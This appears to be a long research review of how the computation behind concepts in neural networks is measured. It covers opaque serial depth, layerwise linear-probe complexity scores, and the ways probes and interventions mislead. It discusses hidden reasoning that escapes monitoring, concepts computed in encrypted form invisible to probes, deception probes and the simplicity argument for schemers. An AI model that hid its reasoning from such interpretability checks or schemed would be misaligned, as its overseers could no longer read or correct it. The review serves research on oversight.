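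Transformers, the standard architecture for language models, apply the same weights at every position in a text. To process a text of 512 tokens, the model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied uses subcomponents about 105,000 times in total, but only about 10,000 different ones are available, so each is used at least ten times on average. Counting each subcomponent once would therefore understate the number of operations, while counting every use would overstate the length of the description.

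The depth that reuse adds depends on what passes from one use to the next. Brown-Cohen and colleagues work out how opaque serial depth grows in several designs. In the table, *L* is the number of layers, *T* the number of tokens, *D* the number of activations per token and *R* the number of hidden reasoning steps.

| Design | What passes from one use of the weights to the next | Growth of opaque serial depth |
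|---|---|---|
| Transformer that reasons in text | Readable tokens | *L* (log *T* + log *D*) |
| Recurrent network | Activations, from each token to the next | (*L* + *T*) log *D* |
| Hidden chain of thought | The final activations of each reasoning step | *L* × *R* (log *T* + log *D*) |
| Permanent memory of activations | Activations, from one query to the next | No limit in terms of *L*, *T* and *D* |

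DiffusionGemma, a real example, starts with a block of random tokens and runs the same network over it up to 48 times, passing tokens and activation vectors from each run to the next. Engels and colleagues report bounds for one run and for 48, which imply that each additional run adds 12,435 levels to the bound but no parameters. The model usually stops after 12 to 16 runs, giving a bound of about 160,000 to 210,000 levels.

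Engels and colleagues also tested whether the vectors contain hidden information. They limited the information in each vector to the model's eight most probable tokens, or to tokens with a probability above 3%, and performance on their benchmarks didn't fall. Many of these tokens were guesses at the final text. If this makes the intermediate states readable, the opaque serial depth drops from 608,016 to 23,571, although the model performs the same operations.

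Opaque serial depth is meant to measure hidden reasoning, so it restarts from zero at every readable point. But the computation behind a concept continues across those points. If a model writes 1,000 tokens before it decides what its developers want, the decision may depend on work done at any of them, even if the final pass is only a few thousand levels deep. To measure how much computation the concept takes, researchers would have to count the work behind the earlier tokens as well, but they would count the reused weights only once when measuring its description length.

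## Can probes at successive layers show how much computation a feature needs?

Unlike most measures of computation, probes at successive layers give a separate result for each concept, and they take little compute to train. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) traces the method to Alain and Bengio, who in 2017 trained linear classifiers on networks' intermediate layers to see how readable information was at each stage. If a concept becomes readable only near the end, the network may have needed most of its layers to compute it.

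*Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (Fel, Béthune and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into a score. It is the main attempt to measure computation through readout.

### A complexity score for 10,000 features

Fel and colleagues trained a ResNet50, a standard image-recognition network, on the 1.2 million labelled photographs of ImageNet. It reached 78.9% accuracy. Its penultimate layer has 2,048 units, but a layer can represent more features than it has units, so they searched for 10,000 directions, ten for each image class, that could be combined in a weighted sum to approximate the layer's activations on any image. Each direction represents a feature, and its weight on a given image is the feature's value, written *z*.

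They then trained linear probes to predict each feature from the activations at earlier layers, using 20,000 images. With the type of linear probe they chose, V-information (the information that a decoder of a given type can extract) has a simple formula:

I_V(*f*_ℓ(**x**) → *z*) = Var(*z*) × R²

Here *f*_ℓ(**x**) stands for the activations at layer ℓ on image **x**, and R² is the share of the feature's variance that the best linear probe explains. The variance is typically about 1, so each layer gets a score of roughly R². The complexity of the feature is 1 minus the average over the *n* layers:

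K(*z*, **x**) = 1 − (1/*n*) Σ_ℓ I_V(*f*_ℓ(**x**) → *z*)

A high K means a complex feature. In both the formula and the appendix, features readable throughout the network score near 0 and features that are hard to read score near 1, although one sentence in the paper reverses the scale.

### Which features are complex, and when they appear

To see what the scores meant, Fel and colleagues grouped the features into 150 clusters and examined 30 of them. The simplest included colour detectors for sky and sea, lines, blurred backgrounds and watermarks. Parts of people and signs of low image quality scored in the middle. Ears, curves, whiskers and insect legs were among the most complex, which fits other evidence that vision models have trouble with thread-like shapes.

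Simple and complex features also take different routes through the network. In each block of a ResNet, a residual connection carries the input forward unchanged, and the block adds its own result to it. Fel and colleagues compared the 100 simplest features with the 100 most complex, using the similarity score CKA. After the third block, the residual connections already carried nearly all the information about the simple features. The complex features built up gradually, through both the residual connections and the new computation in each block. A second ResNet50, analysed with V-information instead of CKA, showed the same overall pattern.

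Complex features also tend to appear later in training. For each feature of the finished network, Fel and colleagues measured how well a linear probe could read it from the penultimate layer after each of the 90 epochs (passes through the training data). They then averaged over epochs instead of layers to score how late the feature appeared. The correlation between this score and K was close to 0.5, so each accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the other.

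Fel and colleagues also measured each feature's importance, which they defined as the average size of its contribution to the network's score for the class the network predicts. After the first epoch, importance had no clear relation to complexity. By the end of training, the most important features were mostly simple. The complex ones still mattered collectively, since the network's performance dropped noticeably as more of them were removed.

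The average complexity of all features rose quickly at first and then levelled off, but among the most important 1% it fell as training went on, meaning that these features became readable at earlier layers. Fel and colleagues compare this to sedimentation, with important features settling towards the input. They suggest that the network was finding shorter computations for these features, much as Levin's search procedure favours programs that are both short and fast.

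There are other possible explanations. Fel and colleagues extracted a new set of features at each epoch, so simple features may have replaced complex ones in the top 1% without any feature becoming simpler. Their measure of importance also gives higher scores to features that occur more often, which they note could explain part of the effect.

### The score in a network of four layers

Suppose a network has four layers, and we score a linear probe for a feature at each layer from 0 (it explains nothing) to 1 (it reads the feature perfectly).

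| Feature | Scores at layers 1 to 4 | K |
|---|---|---|
| Readable throughout | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 |
| Computed at layer 2 and readable from then on | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.25 |
| Computed at layer 4 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.75 |
| Computed at layer 2, but in a form that no linear probe can read until layer 4 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.75 |
| Readable at layer 1, then unreadable until layer 4 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0.5 |
| Gradually more readable | 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 0.375 |

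The fourth row could arise as follows. At layer 2, the network computes a feature *c* that is 0 or 1 equally often. It then replaces *c* with two bits: an unrelated coin flip *r*, and *c* XOR *r*. Since *c* is the XOR of these two bits, a linear probe explains none of its variance. At layer 4, one more XOR gate recovers *c* from the two bits.

This feature has the same K as one that the network finished computing only at layer 4. If the probe also received the products of pairs of activations, K would be 0.25, although the network's computation would be the same.

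### Does each layer make features as readable as it can?

Fel and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that each layer provides the best possible representation for a linear probe, so that a probe at layer ℓ shows what the first ℓ layers can compute. They argue that a classifier has to make its training images linearly separable, and that every layer plausibly contributes to this. They acknowledge that K will overestimate a feature's complexity if the best way to compute the feature involves making it temporarily harder to read.

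The reason they give applies most directly to the last layer, where a linear function turns the activations into class scores. Earlier layers feed into further nonlinear computation, so the network can use a feature there without storing it linearly.

They also say that the assumption clearly fails early in training, when the network could represent some complex features more simply than it does. This affects the sedimentation result. Suppose training removes the XOR mask from the four-layer example. K falls from 0.75 to 0.25, but the network still computes *c* at layer 2 in the same way, and training has removed only the two gates that hid and recovered it. A fall in K can therefore mean either that the network has found a shorter computation or that it stores an old result in a more convenient form.

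Finished networks can violate the assumption too. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) studied vision-language models, which connect an image network to a language model. It trained linear probes to identify the object in a grayscale picture and the object's usual colour. In two of the models, Molmo and mPLUG-Owl, the object and its colour became harder to read within the image network, then easier again after the connection to the language model. The study notes that a nonlinear probe might have recovered more of the information in the layers where the linear probes did worse.

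Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, saw a similar pattern in Pythia-12B, a 36-layer language model. Features from the first few layers faded in the middle of the network and partly returned near the output. This is weaker evidence, because they looked for each feature only along the direction it had in its original layer. A feature that had moved to a new direction would also seem to fade, although a newly trained probe could still read it.

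It is hard to say how often language models store information in a form that linear probes miss. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) compared three decoders on 72 combinations of model and task. The logit lens, which applies the model's own output weights to an earlier layer, succeeded in 61 cases. A version that also adjusts the scale and offset of each activation succeeded in one more, and a small neural network added another five. All three failed in the remaining five. The first two decoders are more restricted than an ordinary linear probe, which can weight the activations freely, so some of the five cases that only the neural network decoded may not have needed a nonlinear decoder.

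### Readable depth, operations and parameters

Even if the assumption held perfectly, K would measure only the depth at which a feature becomes linearly readable, as a share of the network's layers, and not the amount of computation inside each layer. For example, two six-layer networks can both compute the parity of 64 bits and have very different values of K. In the tree of XOR gates, a linear probe succeeds only after the last layer, so K is 5/6, or about 0.83. In the other network, a single layer of 65 ReLUs makes parity linearly readable and five more layers pass the answer along, so the scores are 1 at all six layers and K is 0.

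The wide layer needs 4,225 weights and offsets, compared with 567 for the tree. A random table on 10 bits takes 11,264 when a network stores it in one layer of 1,024 ReLUs, each of which responds to one setting of the bits. A linear probe can read the table's answer from that layer, so K is again 0. None of these networks reuses its weights, so ranking them by number of operations gives the same order. The feature with the highest K therefore takes the fewest parameters and operations.

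K also depends on layers that don't help compute the feature. If a feature becomes readable at the last of four layers, K is 0.75. Adding four layers that only copy it lowers K to 0.375, although the network computes the feature exactly as before.

Depth may still be related to description length on average. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) describes features of language models in a structured language, and finds that features in later layers need longer and more abstract descriptions. But these descriptions specify which texts activate a feature, and a feature with a short description, such as parity, can take a long computation.

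### Similar measures in language models

Researchers have applied the same idea to language models. Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024) found in *Exploring Concept Depth* that probes could handle simple tasks using shallow layers but usually needed deeper layers for more complex ones. *Exploiting Contextual Knowledge in LLMs through V-usable Information based Layer Enhancement* (2025) used the logit lens to track V-information about the correct answer from layer to layer.

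*Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) uses the measure most similar to K, a probe's accuracy averaged over all layers. It also calculates a centre of mass, the average layer number weighted by accuracy and rescaled to run from 0 at the first layer to 1 at the last. Weighting by accuracy makes late features look earlier than they are, because a probe that has learned nothing still gets some answers right. In the four-layer example, a yes-or-no concept that becomes readable only at the last layer has accuracies of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. Its centre of mass is 0.6, only slightly above the 0.5 of a concept that is readable at every layer. Weighting by V-information instead would give the late concept a centre of mass of 1.

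What the probe predicts also matters. Bouwens, in *Layer-Wise Category Structure in Large Language Models*, trained 128 probes on four models to sort 215 prompts into 16 task categories. Logical reasoning was among the categories that became readable relatively early. But a model can recognise a logic problem long before it solves it, so this doesn't mean that reasoning takes little computation.

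Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, record the earliest layer at which a decoder ranks the model's eventual next word highly, and treat that depth as the minimum computation the word requires. Function words such as "the" reached a high rank at earlier layers than nouns and verbs. When an answer had several tokens, the first reached a high rank at a later layer than the rest.

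Gupta and colleagues' own results suggest another reason why function words appear early. In the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the ten most common tokens made up more than 75% of the top predictions, compared with about a third of the final ones. Around 80% of these early predictions later changed. A common word can therefore rank highly before the model has done much with the context, because it is a good default guess. For answers to factual questions, they also recorded the last layer at which the token entered the top ranks, and found a similar pattern.

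Intervening on the layers gives a different result. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) skipped individual layers of Llama models and measured how much this changed the computation in later layers. The influential layers were no deeper for harder maths problems or for factual questions that needed more steps, although they tested only 20 examples at each level. Models they trained from scratch on maths did use more depth for later steps of a calculation.

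The two studies can both be right, because one measures when an answer becomes readable and the other measures which layers affect later computation. Csordás and colleagues also fitted linear maps to predict the activations of a 14-billion-parameter model from those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the larger model spreads similar computation over more layers. A feature could therefore have about the same K in both models even though the larger one uses more layers and more operations to compute it.

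The depth assigned to a concept also varies with the model and the definition of depth. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) reports the relative depth of 17 concepts in each of 23 models. Deception has a mean depth of 0.78 but a median of 0.96, so it must be far shallower in some models than in most. The study also found that whether concepts move earlier or later as Pythia models get larger depends on which of several candidate layers counts as the concept's depth.

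There is also only limited evidence that features in language models move to earlier layers during training. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) found that probes at a fixed middle layer became more accurate as several Pythia models trained. This fits with sedimentation, but it would also happen if the information became more readable at every layer. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, probed all 16 layers of a small OLMo-2 model for the difference between moral and neutral sentences. Average accuracy reached about 95% within 4,000 training steps and barely changed over the next 32,000, so it could no longer reveal any movement between layers.

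Researchers can also trace the computation that makes a probe succeed. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) approximate parts of a language model with simpler features and work backwards from a probe's score to the features that produced it. In Gemma-2-2B, they removed the features that contributed to a probe for toxic language but not to the model's next word. The probe's average score fell from 102.5 to 41.3, and the next word never changed. The same method had almost no effect on a truthfulness probe in Llama-3.2-1B, so it doesn't always find the computation behind a concept. When it works, it identifies components the concept depends on, which scores by layer can't do.

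## When does a probe give a wrong picture of the computation?

A probe can make a concept look more complex than it is if the network represents the concept weakly or in a form that the probe can't read. It can make a concept look simpler than it is if the probe does part of the computation itself. A probe can also read a concept that the network never uses.

### Equal use, unequal presence

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a four-layer network on lists of 32 bits. One output had to match a single bit, and another had to match the parity of four other bits (their sum modulo 2). They call these the easy and hard features. The other 27 bits were noise. The trained network computed both features correctly on every new test example. Both outputs are weighted sums of the last hidden layer,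 so the two features play the same role there.

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, then measured how strongly each feature affects that layer. They used a linear regression to predict the activations from the feature's value, the reverse of what a probe does, and calculated the share of the variance it explained. The share was over 50% for the easy feature and about 5% for the hard one. For a feature that is 0 or 1 equally often, a tenfold difference in explained variance means that the average activations for the two values are about three times as far apart.

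A linear probe could still read both features perfectly from this layer, since the network's own outputs do. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) notes more generally that a high decoding score shows that information is available, but not how much it shapes the activations. This difference matters for methods that treat variance as a sign of importance, such as principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which activations vary most. In this network, the top two directions showed two clean clusters for the easy feature and almost no trace of the hard one. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only those two directions, the network's output was still perfect for the easy feature, but it took at least four directions to do better than chance on the hard one.

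Probes that penalize large weights have the same problem. To produce equally confident answers, a linear probe needs weights about three times as large for the hard feature, so the penalty makes that feature look harder to read. The layer-averaged score K could also be affected, because Fel and colleagues chose their features by how well the features reconstruct a layer's activations, which may have excluded features with little variance.

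The weak feature still affected the network's answers. For each feature, Lampinen and colleagues calculated the difference between the activations predicted for its two values, then added it to the network's activations or subtracted it from them. This reversed the network's answers for that feature without changing its answers for the other. Reversing the answers for the hard feature took a smaller change in the activations.

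### Why the network represents the hard feature more weakly

One cause is the order of learning. The network learned the easy feature almost immediately, but the variance it explained kept growing long afterwards, especially while the network was improving on the hard feature. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on the hard feature first, the gap in explained variance narrowed, but the easy feature still explained more.

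The other cause is that a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways. For example, it can compute the XOR of two bits by checking that at least one is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or by checking separately for "only the first is 1" and "only the second is 1" and combining the results. These methods produce different intermediate activations, and no linear transformation turns one set into the other. The network may therefore represent the pieces of a hard feature strongly even if it represents the finished feature weakly.

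To include the pieces, the researchers gave each possible setting of the relevant input bits its own label (16 labels for four bits) and measured how much variance the labels explained together. A large gap between the two features remained when the network had learned both at once. When it had learned the hard feature first, the gap disappeared, and in some cases the hard feature explained slightly more variance.

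Features that equalled 1 in 10% of the examples also explained less variance than equally difficult features that equalled 1 in half of them. Some of this difference is arithmetic, since the rarer features had only 36% as much variance.

In the main experiment, the feature that takes less computation explains more variance. Copying a bit takes no gates, while computing the parity of four bits takes three XOR gates. But the size of the gap depends on how the network was trained, and the ranking can reverse. In one experiment with ResNets, shape explained the most variance, although it was the slowest feature to learn and colour was the fastest. In networks trained with Adam, a common optimiser, and moderate dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, the hard feature ended up explaining slightly more variance than the easy one. A concept can therefore look more complex than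 it is, or seem to be missing, because it is weakly represented, and can look simpler than it is because it is strongly represented.

### Computing with encrypted values

A system can also use a concept without ever holding it in a readable form. Lampinen and colleagues illustrate this with homomorphic encryption, a type of encryption that allows calculations on encrypted data without decrypting it. A scheme that van Dijk and colleagues published in 2010 shows how this works. In a version with small numbers:

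1. Choose a secret odd number as the key, such as 101.
2. To encrypt a bit, add a small random even number and a random multiple of the key. One bit with the value 1 might become 1 + 4 + 7 × 101 = 712, and another might become 1 + 6 + 12 × 101 = 1,219.
3. To decrypt a number, divide it by the key and look at the remainder. An odd remainder means 1 and an even remainder means 0. Here the remainders are 5 and 7, so both bits are 1.
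4. To get the XOR of the two bits, add the encrypted numbers. The sum is 1,931, which leaves a remainder of 12. This is even, so the answer is 0, as it should be.
5. To find out whether both bits are 1, multiply the encrypted numbers. The product is 867,928, which leaves a remainder of 35. This is odd, so the answer is 1.

These two operations and the constant 1 are enough to build any circuit. The remainders grow with each operation and must stay below the key, so practical schemes use much larger numbers and a way to shrink the remainders.

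With a large enough key, a system could compute the parity of 64 encrypted bits using 63 additions, one for each XOR gate in the tree. Every intermediate sum contains the parity of the bits added so far, but a logistic regression would learn practically nothing about it. Even whether an encrypted number is odd depends on the random multiple of the key. For a secure scheme, no known decoder without the key can do much better in a reasonable time. V-information would therefore stay close to zero until the system decrypted the result, and then jump to 1 bit.

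Encryption makes a concept look more complex than it is, or makes it seem absent. A probe would fail equally on an encrypted concept that took one addition to compute and on one that took a million. Encryption adds some computation, but the probe's failure doesn't show how much.

Lampinen and colleagues present this as an extreme case and don't suggest that trained networks encrypt their activations. Homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and they suggest that similar constraints may push learned systems towards more readable formats. A network that answers in ordinary text would have to decrypt its answer somewhere, so a probe near the output could find the answer, but the network would never have to decrypt the concepts it used along the way.

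### When the decoder does the computation

A powerful decoder causes the opposite error. The decoder with 65 ReLUs, for example, computes parity from raw bits by itself, and control tasks don't reveal this. Researchers hoped to avoid the problem by intervening on the network instead of only reading from it, but interventions have a similar problem.

Causal abstraction is a method for testing whether a network implements a particular algorithm. Researchers choose an algorithm with intermediate variables, such as "are the first two objects the same?". They then train an alignment map, which translates a layer's activations into new coordinates and assigns some of those coordinates to each variable. To test the map, they use interchange interventions, copying one variable's coordinates from one run into another and translating the result back into activations. He and colleagues used the same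 kind of intervention on attention heads. Each intervention succeeds if the network's output matches what the algorithm would produce after the same swap. The success rate is called interchange intervention accuracy.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the alignment map can be any reversible function, a perfect map exists between any algorithm and any network that meet five conditions:

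- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, even if the list never ends. This is true of texts and digital images.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

If every input produces unique activations, an unrestricted map can identify the input from them and compute the algorithm's variables. After a swap, it can return activations that lead to the required output. The map can therefore contain the whole computation, like a giant lookup table.

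The experiments show that researchers can train such maps in practice, even for networks that don't solve the task. One task was to decide whether the objects match in both of two pairs or in neither. With a flexible map, a small network with random weights reached more than 80% interchange intervention accuracy.

In another task, a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and has to name Juana. The algorithm for this task has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. It could be aligned perfectly with Pythia language models of 31 to 410 million parameters with random weights. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map aligned it with the algorithm nearly perfectly at every stage of training.

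In these cases, the concept looks much simpler than it is. The test suggests that a random network has already computed the order of the names in a form that controls its output, but the map supplied the missing computation.

### Are linear maps a remedy?

A linear map can only rotate or stretch the activations, so it can do much less of the computation itself. In experiments by Sutter, Minder and colleagues, the accuracy of linear maps followed the 410-million-parameter model's own performance and approached 100% only at the end of training. We would expect this if the maps were finding something the model had learned.

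However, a linear map misses variables that the network stores nonlinearly, so those variables look more complex than they are. In the third layer of the small network, linear maps did much worse than in earlier layers, while nonlinear ones stayed nearly perfect. Either the network had stored the variables in a form that linear maps can't read, or the nonlinear maps were computing the variables themselves. The researchers call this a dilemma because they know of no principled way to decide how complex a map should be. They lean towards the linear results for the language model but say they can't justify this formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they too may have learned part of the task.

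Another remedy is to test the map on new kinds of input. When the researchers used different names for training and testing, the nonlinear map failed. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) builds a broader reply on this idea. It accepts that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense whenever some map connects them, but argues that a good explanation should also predict what the network will do in new situations. For example, if a child compares pairs of shapes and faces by checking whether each pair matches, the same explanation should predict how the child handles pairs of arrows. A map that doesn't reflect how the network works is unlikely to make such predictions. Linear maps may do better because later parts of a network can easily use linearly stored information.

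Even linear maps can produce false matches. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) start with a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects. They imagine adding a unit that records whether the subject is male or female but has no connections to the rest of the network. The unit can't affect anything, but a linear map can make it look as if gender determines whether the verb is singular or plural.

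Suppose the new unit is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman". Another direction in the activations controls the verb, which is plural when the value along that direction is above 0. Both subjects are singular, so this value is −0.5 for each. The map treats the sum of the two values as a single variable, which is −1.5 for "man" and 0.5 for "woman". Copying the variable from "woman" into "man" therefore means raising the sum by 2, which the intervention does by raising each value by 1. The verb value becomes 0.5, and the model writes a plural verb. Copying from "man" into "woman" lowers each value by 1, and the verb stays singular. The model therefore passes a test for the rule "men take singular verbs and women take plural ones", even though it doesn't follow that rule.

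The authors call such a combination a parasite feature. They prove that linear maps can produce one whenever one direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another controls the output, and that pure rotations can do so under stricter conditions. They also find parasite features in real models, using rotations followed by a linear map on just two dimensions.

Llama 3.1 8B might plausibly use a variable for whether to carry a one when it adds two-digit numbers. Using a linear map, researchers found a two-dimensional part of the activations that seemed to control the carry. But when they removed this part, the model's accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, and removing random parts of the same size left it at 99.1%. This is strong but not conclusive evidence that the model didn't need that part for addition, because models can sometimes compensate for missing components.

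### Readable but unused

The map made the concepts in these examples seem to control the output. In other cases, a concept really is readable, but the network doesn't seem to use it. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) give one of the clearest examples in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*. They trained two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer on strings of nested brackets. To predict a closing bracket, the model has to identify the opening bracket that the closing bracket must match.

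Linear probes could read how deeply nested each position was, and how far apart two brackets were in the nested structure. On harder versions of the task, the correlation between predicted and actual depth was 0.67. But removing the depth direction from the activations didn't lower accuracy. Removing the two dimensions that best encoded distance had almost no effect, while removing random dimensions did substantial damage.

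The model relied on attention instead. At a closing bracket, the second layer attended almost entirely to the matching opening bracket. Blocking this link lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with 1 point for a random link. A small model trained on subject–verb agreement behaved similarly, and blocking the link from subject to verb reduced accuracy to chance in three of four training runs.

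Even here, "unused" may be too strong. Sharma and colleagues intervened on the signals that determine where the attention head attends and found that the depth and distance directions did contribute. The model may therefore use the information to choose the right bracket, even though removing it from the main activations does little harm. The models are also tiny, and in both tasks the answer depends on finding a single earlier word or bracket.

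In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found a partial mismatch in a larger model, Gemma-2-9B, between the features that matched a probe and those that affected the model's answer. The probe was for whether statements are true, and the model was told to answer deceptively. They broke the activations into 16,384 features and ranked them in two ways, by how closely each matched the probe and by how strongly the model's answer responded to it. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both lists, though chance would give fewer than one.

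Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both lists changed 13% of the model's answers. Removing features that mattered only to the probe changed about 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. Removing 54 shared features changed 27%. The gap between shared and probe-only features was smaller when the researchers ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. Removing shared features then changed 12% of answers, compared with 8.5% for probe-only features. The probe had therefore found some features that the model uses, but its weights did not reliably show which ones.

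A model can also give a wrong answer while its activations contain the right one. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) trained a probe on the final layer using only cases where the model chose the wrong candidate. The probe identified the correct answer 74% of the time, compared with about 2% for guessing.

Unlike an overly powerful decoder, a probe for an unused concept can be right about how easily a later layer could read it. But the probe's success makes it seem that the concept already guides behaviour, when the network may still need new connections to use it. Pointing to the concept can therefore look simpler than it is.

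### What intervention tests can miss

An intervention test checks whether changing a concept's representation changes the model's behaviour in the expected way, which no probe can show by itself. But a failed intervention doesn't prove that the model ignores the concept. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) tested Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters at eight points in training. A linear probe could read the target variable almost perfectly in every model from the first point, after 1,000 steps. Xun then pushed the activations along the probe's direction at one layer. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training stage, this had no more effect than pushing in a random direction. Of the other five, four early cases showed a harmful effect and one showed a helpful effect.

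Xun deliberately chose a very weak intervention, so these results mainly show that a good direction for reading a concept may be a poor one for changing it. The model could still be using the concept through other directions or layers. In *Stories in Space* (2026), for example, pushing the activations along a probe's direction at one layer didn't change the model's behaviour, because the effect faded within a few layers. Pushing at a range of layers made the effect last to the output.

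The choice of layer matters too. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) studied Chameleon-7B, a model that handles both text and images. A probe along one direction worked throughout layers 0 to 15, but intervening along that direction had its largest and by far its clearest effect at layer 5. Someone who intervened only at another of these layers could underestimate how much the model uses the concept.

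Interventions can also succeed for the wrong reason. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that interventions often create activations that the network would never produce by itself. Suppose a network's natural activations for some class fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) are natural, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the origin and therefore outside the circle.

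Unusual activations can be harmless if later layers ignore how they differ from normal ones. But they can also trigger pathways in the network that are normally dormant, and these may produce exactly the output the researchers expected. Grant and colleagues found unusual activations with three common methods, though they stress that this alone doesn't invalidate the results. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) notes that researchers disagree about how often dormant pathways matter in practice. It tests detectors on interventions where it is known whether the mechanism was wrong.

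Even a natural and successful intervention may give an incomplete account. Lampinen and colleagues point out that researchers usually intervene on representations they have already found with methods such as regression or principal component analysis. If those methods miss weakly represented features, the interventions will miss them too. Also, if two mechanisms contribute to an answer, a strong enough intervention on one may determine the answer completely and make that mechanism look like the only one.

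### A workable standard for probes

Probes can still be useful despite these problems. Lampinen and colleagues defend a pragmatic standard that many neuroscientists use. Under this standard, a pattern of activity represents a concept if researchers can reliably decode the concept from it and if changing the pattern changes behaviour in the expected way. Both features in the parity experiment meet this standard, including the one that explains only 5% of the variance.

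Requiring a causal effect excludes a concept that the probe can read but the network doesn't use, while requiring reliable decoding excludes a direction that controls the output but carries no information about the concept. Researchers also have to check that the network itself connects the information to the output, because an alignment map can combine two unrelated directions into one apparent feature, called a parasite feature, that passes both tests.

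*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), which studies models that control robots, adds a test between reading a concept with a probe and intervening on the activations. A probe for an object's position might have learned only where the red mug is, if the mug was the target in every training example. The researchers therefore change the inputs and test the same probe without retraining it. They then push the activations to a new value and check whether the model's actions change accordingly.

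*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* also requires that a representation can be wrong. For example, if researchers set a network's variable for "these two faces match" to "no" when the faces do match, the network should respond as if they don't.

A concept that passes all these tests is present in the activations and affects behaviour, which is good evidence that a later part of the network can use it. But the tests don't measure the computation that produced it. For example, if a unit holds the parity of some input bits, flipping that unit changes the output in the same way whether the network computed the parity with a tree of XOR gates or looked it up in a table.

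## Does training favour short descriptions, small circuits or easily read features?

A simplicity argument for schemers has two premises: that a schemer is simpler than an aligned model in some respect, and that training favours models that are simple in that respect. The second premise is a claim about inductive bias, which the training data can't settle. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give the example of an unknown function on the whole numbers from 0 to 18 that maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. The rule "return the input" fits, and so does "return the remainder when *x* + (*x* − 4)(*x* − 8)(*x* − 11) is divided by 19". For 0, the first rule gives 0 and the second gives 9. Altogether 19¹⁶ functions fit, and they split evenly among the 19 possible answers for 0, so a learner can beat chance only if it prefers some of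 these functions in advance.

Researchers have suggested that networks prefer functions with short descriptions, functions with small circuits, or features that are easy to read from the input.

### Deep learning as a search for short programs

Solomonoff induction is an idealised way of learning that considers every possible program and halves a program's starting probability for each extra bit of length. No computer can carry it out, but some researchers think deep learning is a practical approximation, in which training searches for compact algorithms that explain the data. This is called the program-synthesis view.

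An effect known as grokking is one piece of evidence that training favours short descriptions. A small transformer learns addition modulo 113 from about 30% of the possible pairs of numbers. It soon memorises these pairs but does no better than chance on the rest. After much more training, it rapidly improves and gets nearly all of the rest right. By then it represents numbers as positions on circles and adds them by adding angles. Both solutions fit the training pairs almost perfectly, so a better fit doesn't explain the change. The second solution replaces thousands of stored answers with one procedure.

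A single task can't show that networks generally prefer short descriptions. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, tested the idea more systematically. They used networks that take 7 bits and output one. There are 128 possible inputs and therefore 2¹²⁸ possible functions. The researchers drew random weights 100 million times and recorded which function each network computed. Kolmogorov complexity is impossible to compute, so they estimated it by how well a compression method shortens the list of 128 answers. The probability P(*f*) of a function *f* with estimated complexity K(*f*) stayed below a limit that falls exponentially:

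P(*f*) ≲ 2^(−*a*K(*f*) + *b*)

Here *a* and *b* are constants. Because this is only an upper limit, complex functions must be rare, but some simple functions can be rare too.

To find out whether this bias helps networks learn, Mingard and colleagues weakened it in some networks by drawing the weights from a wider distribution. They then trained both kinds of network on 64 of the inputs and tested them on the other 64. Networks with the stronger bias made far fewer mistakes when the target function was simple, but both kinds did badly when it was very complex. A learner that chose at random among the 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training data did no better than chance.

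Even with the weakened bias, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average one. But the number of functions with complexity K grows as 2^K, and the weakened bias was too small to offset that growth. In the other networks, the stronger bias nearly offset it, so each level of complexity had about the same total probability.

This cancellation matters for schemers because a strong bias towards simplicity doesn't imply that training will usually produce the simplest goal. If the same kind of bias applied to goals, any particular simple goal would be far more likely than any particular complex one. But there would be so many complex goals that, together, they would be about as likely as the simple ones.

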